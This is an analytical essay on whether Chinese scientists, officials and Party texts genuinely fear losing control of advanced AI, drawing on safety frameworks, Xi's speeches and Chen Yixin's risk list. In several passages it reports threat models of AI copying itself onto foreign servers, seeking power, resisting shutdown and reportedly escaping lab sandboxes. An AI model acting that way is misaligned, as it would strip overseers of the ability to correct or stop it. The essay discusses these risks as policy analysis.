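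His explanation allows for fear to come later, as models improve. A second reason for doubt, confidence that the state could stop a rogue system, would not fade so easily. According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the New York Times report, Beijing could respond by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. These measures would work against a system confined to Chinese data centres, but would do much less against one that had already copied itself onto servers abroad.

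Other doubters question the motives of the people giving the warnings. Chinese media reports have called American companies' warnings "fear marketing" meant to protect their lead, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Zhou's (2026) newsletter essay *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* similarly treats the American debate as a contest over who gets to define danger and write the rules. Liang Fang, who works on safety at Concordia AI, gave the New York Times a cultural explanation, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*. Liang said that Chinese tradition treats people as part of nature, so technology looks more like a companion than a destroyer. That may help explain a difference in mood, but it doesn't account for Zeng's and Yao's worries.

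Outright rejection of the risk is hard to find among company heads. DeepSeek's chief executive talks about other dangers, such as monopolies over computing power and destructive competition, according to a Guardian essay by Lavender Au, a writer in Beijing, published in Bulgarian as *Глас от Пекин*. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded an AI company in 2023, has become more worried about the risk. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that he had focused on deepfakes and bias but later proposed assigning at least a fifth of AI researchers to safety.

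Anonymous respondents were blunter, and some who opposed a pause in 2023, or thought it pointless, said that large models were overrated and the concerns "meaningless". Chinese executives may privately agree, but they have little to gain from saying so when the leadership speaks of preventing loss of control.

### The Western signatories are selected too

Bengio and Russell don't represent their field either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. But in a 2023 survey described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median researcher put the chance of something like human extinction at 5 per cent. Both results could be accurate, since a person can take a 5 per cent chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about misuse.

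The 2023 survey had a selection problem of its own, since most of the researchers invited didn't answer. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* describes a way to reduce this problem by offering payment and keeping the invitation vague, so that people can't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and one of about 20,000 researchers invited, read the questions and declined because he thought they assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

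Chinese readers also see a selected sample of American scientists. Cowhig (2026) translated a Global Times report, carried by Guangming Online in September 2026, on a "doomsday warning" from three researchers at Anthropic. Judging American computer scientists by those three would be the same mistake as judging Chinese ones by the IDAIS lists.

### Whether influence matters more than numbers

Proponents of working with China can reply that it matters little whether these scientists are typical, because a few senior advisers can move policy. The scientists heard abroad include some very senior ones. MIRI notes that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng all help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. Top officials also hear from specialists directly. One older briefing, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, covers topics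 from the origins of AI in 1956 to proposals for China's own policy.

This is a good reply to the claim that the worried scientists are too few to matter. In the worked example, the 20 alarmed scientists foreigners hear might include the people the Politburo trusts on AI, in which case the views of the other 380 would have little influence.

But it saves the argument only if premise two is true, that is, if the scientists' fear reflects the Party-state's view or shapes it. Access alone doesn't show this. Officials can take an adviser's recommendations on chips and ignore the warning about losing control of AI, or consult one of the 360 scientists who aren't alarmed. They may also have appointed a worried scientist for another reason, such as a Turing Award.

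Even if the advisers prevailed, how many others shared their views would still matter, because the engineers who build China's models would have to apply any safety tests or limits the two governments agreed on. If Cai is right about his colleagues, many of those engineers would think the effort unnecessary.

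## Whether the scientists speak for the Party-state

Three explanations are plausible for why senior Chinese scientists can warn about losing control of AI without getting into trouble. They may be repeating a line that officials have approved. Logogram thinks prominent experts sometimes do this whether or not they agree with the line. Officials may not share the fear but tolerate the warnings because they help China's diplomacy. Or the scientists may believe what they say and be persuading officials to agree.

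Premise two needs either persuasion or an approved line that the leaders themselves believe. If only one explanation were true, this is roughly what an observer should see:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved line | Officials speak first and scientists soon follow | Scientists repeat official phrases | No change, because officials had already decided |
| Diplomacy | Warnings cluster around summits and foreign visits | More stress on safety in English than in Chinese | New dialogues and organizations, but few duties for Chinese developers |
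| Persuasion | Scientists speak first and officials follow months or years later | Scientists' phrases turn up in official texts | Rules at home that cost Chinese developers something |

Several explanations can be true at once, since one ministry may want Andrew Yao at a summit for his prestige while another takes his advice. Officials may also have come to worry about AI without the scientists' help. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how leaders see the country's technological and economic position. If so, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 might have turned leaders' attention to AI risk anyway, and the timing alone would not show whether scientists had persuaded them.

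The scientists mostly spoke before the Party-state did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risks to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Several prominent scientists signed international warnings in 2023, but Xi seems not to have called AI's risks "unprecedented" until April 2025.

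When the Party does set a line, people follow it quickly. About a week after the Politburo's AI session that April, provincial leaders were scrambling to show they agreed with Xi, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. A joint initiative by 16 scientific associations also looks like an approved line. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* that the associations want an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" framework, a phrase that would fit easily into a Foreign Ministry speech.

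In July 2024, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a much more powerful "new species", and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Diplomacy doesn't fully explain the speech, because the conference was almost exclusively domestic until 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

### How an expert's idea becomes a rule

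In his 2023 account of Chinese rule-making, Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Academics, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue about what to do, and ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between these layers.

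Outside experts influenced the content of China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, but the Party had already chosen the subject. It worried that ByteDance's news apps were weakening its control of public debate. In December 2020 its Central Committee called for measures on such algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration published a draft in August 2021. Meanwhile, academics and journalists had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers. The final rules included protections for those workers, which had little to do with the Party's original worry.

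Officials can also pick up phrases from outside government. The Chinese technology company Tencent popularized "deep synthesis" as a blander name for deepfakes, and regulators adopted it. This is a precedent for scientists who hope to influence official language, but it also shows that they compete with companies that may want lighter rules.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the details of these rules, and he could often trace their provisions to academics or think tanks. He names Xue Lan of Tsinghua University among the notable scholars in the debate. But the rules he studied dealt mainly with online content, and he says experts have more room to argue when a subject isn't politically sensitive. Now that Xi himself has spoken about loss of control, officials may be more willing to listen to scientists about it but less willing to hear disagreement.

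### What Zheng Nanning told the Politburo

Zheng Nanning is a good test of whether scientists persuade the leadership, because he briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and gave a clear public warning about loss of control that July. But almost nothing is known about the briefing. The fullest public account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), describes his part in one sentence. He gave an "explanatory lecture" on developing and supervising AI and "put forth suggestions for work". His slides are not public.

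Xinhua gives much more space to Xi's remarks, which were mostly about chips, data, talent and putting AI to use. One paragraph was about risk. Xi wanted systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, but he didn't say how AI might cause a disaster.

The claim that Zheng warned the Politburo about runaway AI is therefore an inference from what he said three months later. It is a reasonable guess, but he could have formed or sharpened his view after April. Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. The warning was also easy to overlook. *WAIC2025* (宋 and 陈, 2025), an article in a Chinese trade newspaper, covered his speech and reported his division of AI's history into four stages, but not his fear of losing control. It did report the same fear from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, so the subject wasn't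 off limits. Any official effort to promote Zheng's warning as an approved line was therefore not very effective.

Even if Zheng did warn the Politburo, he may not have changed anyone's mind during the session. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk writes that Party staff choose the lecturer and work with them to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. One professor needed more than three months to prepare for a 2013 session, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The leader usually uses these sessions to announce his opinion rather than to form it. Xi's staff presumably knew what Zheng would say, so any persuasion probably happened beforehand.

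ChinaTalk calls it encouraging that both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and later Zheng, have been vocal about its risks. But its evidence of Gao's concern is a paper on artificial general intelligence that he wrote with Huang Tiejun and others in 2021, which can't explain why the Party chose him three years earlier. Zheng had at least called AI a double-edged sword before his briefing. In DigiChina's collection of responses to Zheng's briefing, Helen Toner of Georgetown University draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of speaker. Zheng made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, which suggests to her that the Politburo had no special interest in the large models then transforming the field.

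Xi's wording is better evidence of influence than Zheng's invitation. ChinaTalk likens it to the wording of a document from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Two months before the session, the association had proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version has only "early warning" (预警), without "thresholds", which is closer to Xi's language but also a more ordinary phrase.

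Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out in DigiChina that similar mechanisms appeared in China's 2021 AI ethics norms and in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. Xi's staff may have applied the usual language of emergency planning to AI. But the 2021 norms came from a committee that Xue Lan chaired, and Xue had lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management. This makes Xue a more likely source of the wording than Zheng.

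Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in the same collection that Xi borrowed another phrase, "global public good", from the Venice statement of the scientists' dialogues. Xi may well have picked up the phrase there, but he used it about the benefits of AI, especially for poorer countries, while Xue and the other Venice signatories used it about AI safety. ChinaTalk's author notes this difference, and also that Xi said "international" rather than "global".

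### Who built CnAISDA, and what it can do

The idea for CnAISDA came largely from abroad. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes, and some leading Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. When the American AI researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as encouragement.

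According to Singer and colleagues, groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September 2024, Yi Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" during a speech at the United Nations, but months passed without an official announcement.

The association finally launched in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Two research institutes hosted the event, including Xue's at Tsinghua. A vice-premier led China's official delegation to the summit, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an attendee's account, describes the delegation as low-key.

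CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member because it does little work on AI but a lot on industrial policy. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to argue for development against the safety experts. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the association, but its main public champion has been Fu Ying, a former diplomat who was not named on its website.

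Fu wrote in February 2025 that it had government support. At the World AI Conference that July, Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this in public. He runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, which Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier might be the sponsor. Nobody has published the terms of that support.

In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. It also had no visible role in testing models, which its members do separately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026.

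Most of the association's known work consists of meetings. At the 2025 World AI Conference it organized a three-hour session on development and safety. According to Concordia AI, this was the first of the conference's main sessions to deal explicitly with safety. There CAICT and an industry alliance released a revised version of the 2024 company pledge, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. The companies promised to join international safety dialogues and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but they didn't define those risks.

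A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). No later public activity has been found, nor any sign that the association has gained the power to test models or restrain their developers.

### Why the government backed it

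Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions of AI. They interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, but no official has explained the decision, so they inferred the motive from what the government allowed the association to become.

When foreign safety institutes formed an international network, they left China out, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a bid to be included in international discussions. The institute's design fits this conclusion well, since a government chiefly worried about runaway AI would probably have started with testers and a budget, as Britain did. The name also fits, because "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

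By early 2025, countries no longer had to talk about catastrophe to join global discussions of AI safety. France and India had announced their own institutes that January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders nevertheless put "catastrophic or existential risks" in their launch document, in both languages. The scientists' own fears explain this choice better than the government's diplomacy does. Beijing could have wanted to take part in global discussions while the people it sent wanted to use them to reduce the danger.

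China now also has a more ambitious channel for its AI diplomacy. In July 2026 it held a signing ceremony for the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, according to the weekly bulletin of a Chinese industrial cybersecurity centre. If CnAISDA had been only a way to be heard abroad, the government would have had less reason to keep it going. CnAISDA was still active that month, which suggests it has some other purpose, but only weakly, since allowing one evening meeting takes the government little effort.

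Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of the association's influence at home based on how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety at the 2025 World AI Conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were modest. Premier Li Qiang said that AI should always remain under human control, but Concordia AI found his message much the same as the year before. The conference produced a governance plan with detailed safety proposals but named no government body to carry them out. In October 2025, AI Frontiers still saw obstacles to turning the association's "ambition into influence".

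### Which scientists the premise fits

The evidence that a scientist has persuaded officials is strongest for Xue Lan. He advises the State Council, has lectured to the Politburo and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethics norms, which called for keeping AI under human control. He has probably influenced official policy on AI risk. But his visible influence is on procedures such as monitoring and early warning, which officials might want for many kinds of accident, so it doesn't show that he has convinced them an AI could escape human control.

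Yao and Zeng have access, but their influence is harder to trace. Xi sent Yao a letter in 2024 praising his scientific work, but not his warnings. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee. Zheng had the best audience, but no one outside the room knows what he said.

Fu Ying fits the diplomatic explanation best. In the article announcing CnAISDA, she called for the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks, then defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings about them. Many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so she was siding with Chinese companies on a question where caution might have hurt them.

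There is little evidence that Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and the company executives who signed the dialogue statements speak for anyone but themselves. Premise two therefore holds in part for a few well-placed advisers, and mostly in its weaker form, that they have helped shape how officials prepare for AI risks. Yao has said that AI could eliminate humanity, but knowing whether Xi agrees would require Xi's own words.

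## What the Party and government have written about losing control

Xi Jinping and several government bodies have written about the danger of losing control of AI, and their wording has become more specific since 2023. But the most detailed texts are not binding. In the most authoritative text, the Party's Central Committee asked for a system to supervise AI *anquan* without saying what the system should guard against.

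The rank of a text matters because a Central Committee decision sets work for every ministry, while ministries can ignore a standards committee's advice. A minister's signed article may show only what one ministry thinks.

| Date | Text | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi | A proposal to other countries |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The Party's Central Committee | Sets Party policy for about five years, but isn't a law |
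| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, a national standards committee | Guidance |
| April 2025 | Remarks to the Politburo | Xi | Direction to officials |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The Chinese government | A proposal to other countries |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre | Guidance |
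| July 2026 | World AI Conference speech | Xi | Direction to officials and proposals to other countries |
| 1 September 2026 | A list of five AI risks | Wang Lihong, Cyberspace Administration | None |
| 13 September 2026 | A signed article on AI *anquan* | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | None in law |

### Human control in the texts of 2023 and 2024

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi called on countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the line to ethical norms that Xue Lan's committee issued two years before the Initiative. Those norms were soft law from a single ministry, so Xi's use of the line gave it much more authority.

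The Initiative doesn't explain how people might lose control. Its opening refers only to risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知的各种风险), according to the Chinese text on a Xi'an Jiaotong University website. Its second proposal is more specific about politics. It says that companies selling AI abroad should obey local laws, and that nobody should use a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. Beijing's worry about AI as a political weapon therefore appears in these texts at least as early as Xi's line about human control.

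In July 2024, the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy. The official English version of the plenum's decision includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Because the Chinese term is 人工智能安全, AI *anquan*, the clause alone doesn't show whether the Central Committee was thinking of accidents, enemies or censorship.

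Sheehan infers the clause's meaning from the surrounding text. It appears in the public safety part of a section on national security, alongside disaster relief, food, drugs and biological hazards. The decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere, so he is confident that the clause isn't about censoring chatbots. He thinks the leadership had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics.

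The Party's later explanations were mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An op-ed in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns by calling for work on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

The decision is good evidence that the leadership wanted to supervise AI as a public danger, but not that it thought AI could escape human control. The clause would apply equally to a faulty system that shut down a power grid and to one that resisted its own shutdown.

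### The two safety frameworks

TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework two months after the plenum. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, an outline by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the framework covers defects in the models (such as bias and poor interpretability), weaknesses in data and supply chains, and harms from using AI online, in the physical world, in people's thinking and in ethics. One of the many risks it lists, under ethics, is plainly loss of control, the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

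Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and covers nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the main change as a deeper treatment of catastrophe, open-source models and jobs. A new appendix sets out principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. The drafters want a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", they suggest "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control".

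These countermeasures work only while the operator can still reach the system. They would not stop copies on foreign servers or open-source models running on users' own machines. The drafters worry about open-source models mainly because criminals can retrain them and because defects can spread to products built on them. They propose strengthening assessment of how such defects spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

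Framework 2.0 also has a passage about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", but this refers to a different danger. The concern is that "extremist groups and terrorists" will learn from an AI system how to build such weapons, even if the system does exactly what its user asks. Framework 2.0 therefore calls for developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. That could make terrorism harder, but it wouldn't stop a model from resisting shutdown, so the passage doesn't belong in a count of official references to losing control of AI.

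Chinese specialists also use the term in more than one way. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. According to the glossary, the term can mean either that a system fails to follow rules or human intentions, or that humans lose the ability to manage it. Proponents of working with China have only the second danger in mind.

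Neither framework is binding, though TC260 can turn its advice into standards quickly. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, it published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out that framework. Some of those standards had taken effect by October 2025, but they dealt with labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Such a standard could eventually put stricter duties on the most capable models.

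Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks are mainly for a domestic audience, though the official English translations of both versions suggest they might also be diplomacy. Chinese officials released version 2.0 during the country's annual Cybersecurity Week and took a different initiative, on spreading the benefits of AI, to the United Nations the following week. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories also helped write version 2.0, and Beijing wouldn't have needed its own companies to work through technical countermeasures if it had only wanted to impress foreigners.

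Chinese experts largely agree on the direction of the change. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told readers of China Daily that the framework's core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But both were explaining an official text to the public and had good reason to present the update as important.

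### Xi's own words

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities (前所未有) and unprecedented risks (前所未遇). In Zhang Xin's op-ed *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* for Huanqiu, the Chinese edition of Global Times, these risks range from biased algorithms and deepfakes to lost jobs "and even" (乃至) technology out of control (技术失控). Zhang evidently thought Xi's remark could cover loss of control, but as the most extreme case.

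The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China announced in Shanghai that July, is weaker evidence of what worries the leadership at home because it is a set of proposals to other countries.

*以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, published in People's Daily in June 2026, called AI a key variable affecting national security (影响国家安全的关键变量). It then quoted Xi on the need to identify and prevent AI's potential risks and to protect the interests of the people and national security (维护人民利益和国家安全). The quotation could reflect worry about runaway AI or about American spies equally well.

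The July 2026 speech is more explicit. Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control and keeping AI under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), and he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted governments to pay close attention to endogenous and derivative risks (内生和衍生风险), meaning those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. Chen Zhimin's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), a People's Daily article, quotes the Chinese text of the speech at length.

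Right after the line about human control, he called for joint opposition to stretching the concept of national security in AI (泛化国家安全概念) and to countries putting their own security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but Beijing often makes this complaint about American restrictions on selling chips to China. Western advocates who quote only the line about human control leave out his implicit criticism of the country they want China to work with.

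Another line from the speech is much weaker evidence than it seems. Xi wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), so that this "thousand-li horse", a proverbial fast horse, could run fast and steadily. People's Daily used the image in the headline of *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026). But "controllable" here is *kekong*, the old and ambiguous policy word. The image is also hard to reconcile with slowing down, which the Foreign Ministry has rejected.

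Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), one commentary in a series, dealt specifically with the safety part of the speech. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, in the English-language Global Times, focused more on Chinese chips, patents and open-source models.

Xi has publicly endorsed the fear of losing control of AI more than once, but he hasn't explained how it might happen. In this he is closer to the scientists who sign other people's warnings than to those who give their own reasons. An explanation may be too much to expect from a head of state, since leaders rarely discuss technical dangers in detail in speeches. But without one, it is difficult to tell whether he fears a machine with aims of its own or wants to be ready for any serious accident.

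### The dispute over anquan

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Alex Colville of the China Media Project are among those who disagree about what Chinese officials mean by AI *anquan*. Sheehan sees growing overlap with Western ideas of AI safety. Colville thinks Western researchers are too quick to see agreement in a word the Party also uses for protecting its own rule.

In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that when the Party talked about AI safety in the past, it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. But over the previous year, he said, it had begun to use the term in a way "more aligned with Western usage". His main evidence was the plenum decision and its explainers, which tended to group AI with large industrial accidents. He also said that deepfakes would not fall under 人工智能安全 (AI safety)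 in these policy documents.

Colville's later reply, published by the China Media Project, starts from the chatbot standards that put "core socialist values" first. The Cyberspace Administration released the standards in March 2025, to take effect that November. They cover 31 risks and require developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Companies must meet the standards and file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before they can legally launch it in China.

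Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also praised the government. He reports too few questions to measure how common such answers are. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' Beijing statement on red lines, which endorsed limits on self-copying AI, yet the company's chatbot denies that Taiwan ever democratized. Its managers presumably regard both the limits and the denial as matters of *anquan* (safety or security).

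Sheehan and Colville disagree more about which texts show what the Party cares about than about the facts. Sheehan relies mostly on high-level policy and non-binding guidance, and Colville on rules that developers have to obey. In their article on Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer accept that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Colville's evidence is therefore a better guide to what the government enforces now, and Sheehan's to what it might regulate next.

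Political security is also a reason to fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. A government that checks what chatbots say about Taiwan would probably worry about an AI it couldn't control. This argument makes the fear more plausible, but it doesn't show that officials have thought it through.

### What Chen Yixin wrote

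Two Chinese officials published lists of AI risks in September 2026, and they seem to have disagreed about whether to include loss of control. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five risks at a press conference on 1 September. The Chinese news site Jiemian (界面) reported the list in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), and its keywords for the story include *shikong* ("loss of control"). An anonymous English summary, *China Outlines Five Major AI Security Risks and Agent-Based Threat Escalation*, says one of the five is loss of control when frontier models escape their sandboxes, the closed environments that developers use for testing. The summary is a weak source, but its description fits the escapes from American laboratories that summer, which TC260 was also examining.

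Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a longer list on 13 September in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. He is also secretary of the ministry's Party committee. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduces his opening, where he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition (全球科技竞争的主战场). His six risks appear in the financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026):

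- **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
- **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws and write malware. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describes a new stage of automated attack and defence with "AI against AI" (AI对AI).
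- **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products. Attackers can also take over devices through open-source agents such as "Lobster" (龙虾).
- **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, automated decisions make it unclear who is responsible, and the law can't keep up.
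- **Warfare.** AI has become a key part of military operations, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six is AI escaping human control. The passage on agents comes close in its wording, but the danger it describes is a hacker taking control of the agent. Automated cyberattacks could lead to a loss of control if the software chose its own targets, but Chen worries that some countries and organizations can now attack more easily. Opaque algorithms could make a dangerous system harder to detect, but he connects them with prejudice and unclear responsibility.

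Chen also puts politics first in his remedies. According to United Daily News's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), he begins with upholding the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data (党管互联网、党管数据). He then calls for coordination between departments, early warning, research on chips and other core technologies, better laws, public mobilization and, last, international cooperation. The early-warning system could cover loss of control, since he wants it to study potential risks from emerging technology, but he also wants more computing infrastructure.

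Foreign readers came to different conclusions. A US official said the article matched private thinking in Beijing about growing risks. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The New York Times took a similar view, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* (2026). It quoted Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who thought Chen was telling companies and foreign rivals that China would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

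The risks and remedies Chen describes support the accounts in Bloomberg and the New York Times. The US official may also be right, because Beijing's private worries could be growing even if they aren't about runaway AI. But the article is poor evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

It is also poor evidence that they don't. Chen's ministry catches spies and protects the Party's rule, so he had good reason to write about enemies. He may have left the subject of runaway AI to the Cyberspace Administration. Xi had publicly warned about runaway AI only two months earlier. Gao's conclusion is also too strong. Even if political security is non-negotiable for Beijing, it still agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with Washington less than two weeks later.

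English readers could easily have missed how political the article was. China Daily's headline was *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), and the line beneath it was about technology outpacing the law. "Risk control" sounds like engineering, whereas Cowhig's translation has "Security Barrier" in the title, which is closer to the article's emphasis on enemies.

Chen's article also weakens one of Sheehan's claims. In 2024 Sheehan thought deepfakes fell outside AI *anquan* in the policy documents he was reading, but Chen's article on AI *anquan* includes them in the first risk it describes. Wang's list, if the summary is accurate, supports Sheehan's broader point that the term now covers loss of control. This breadth could cause trouble even if the two governments promised only to tell each other about serious AI *anquan* incidents. Beijing could report a wave of deepfaked rumours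 about the Party, Washington could report a model that had escaped from a laboratory, and each could reasonably think it had kept the promise.

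## The organizations that carry Chinese views to Western readers

Most people who argue in English about China and AI risk can't read the Chinese texts, so they rely on a few organizations that carry views and people between Chinese and Western AI safety circles. The main ones are Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum, the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and MIRI. Several openly want China and the West to cooperate, so it matters how they choose what to pass on.

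### Who they are

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. Concordia publishes an English newsletter and a regular report on AI safety in China, and it tests models for dangerous abilities. Kwan Yee Ng manages its work with the United Nations, the AI summits and Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts), according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. Concordia's best-documented ties inside China are to state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory rather than to ministries.

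Concordia aimed to influence policy from early on. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization separate from the Carnegie Endowment, its staff explained why they had written their first report in English. British policymakers were debating in the summer of 2023 whether to invite China to the first AI safety summit, which Concordia saw as a "unique opportunity" to bring the major powers together.

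The Safe AI Forum, which has staff in Britain, organizes the IDAIS meetings, so it mainly has access to the scientists who attend, some of whom advise officials. It also does research. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls cooperation between the two countries "crucial" in its first sentence, so it starts from the position that others are trying to establish.

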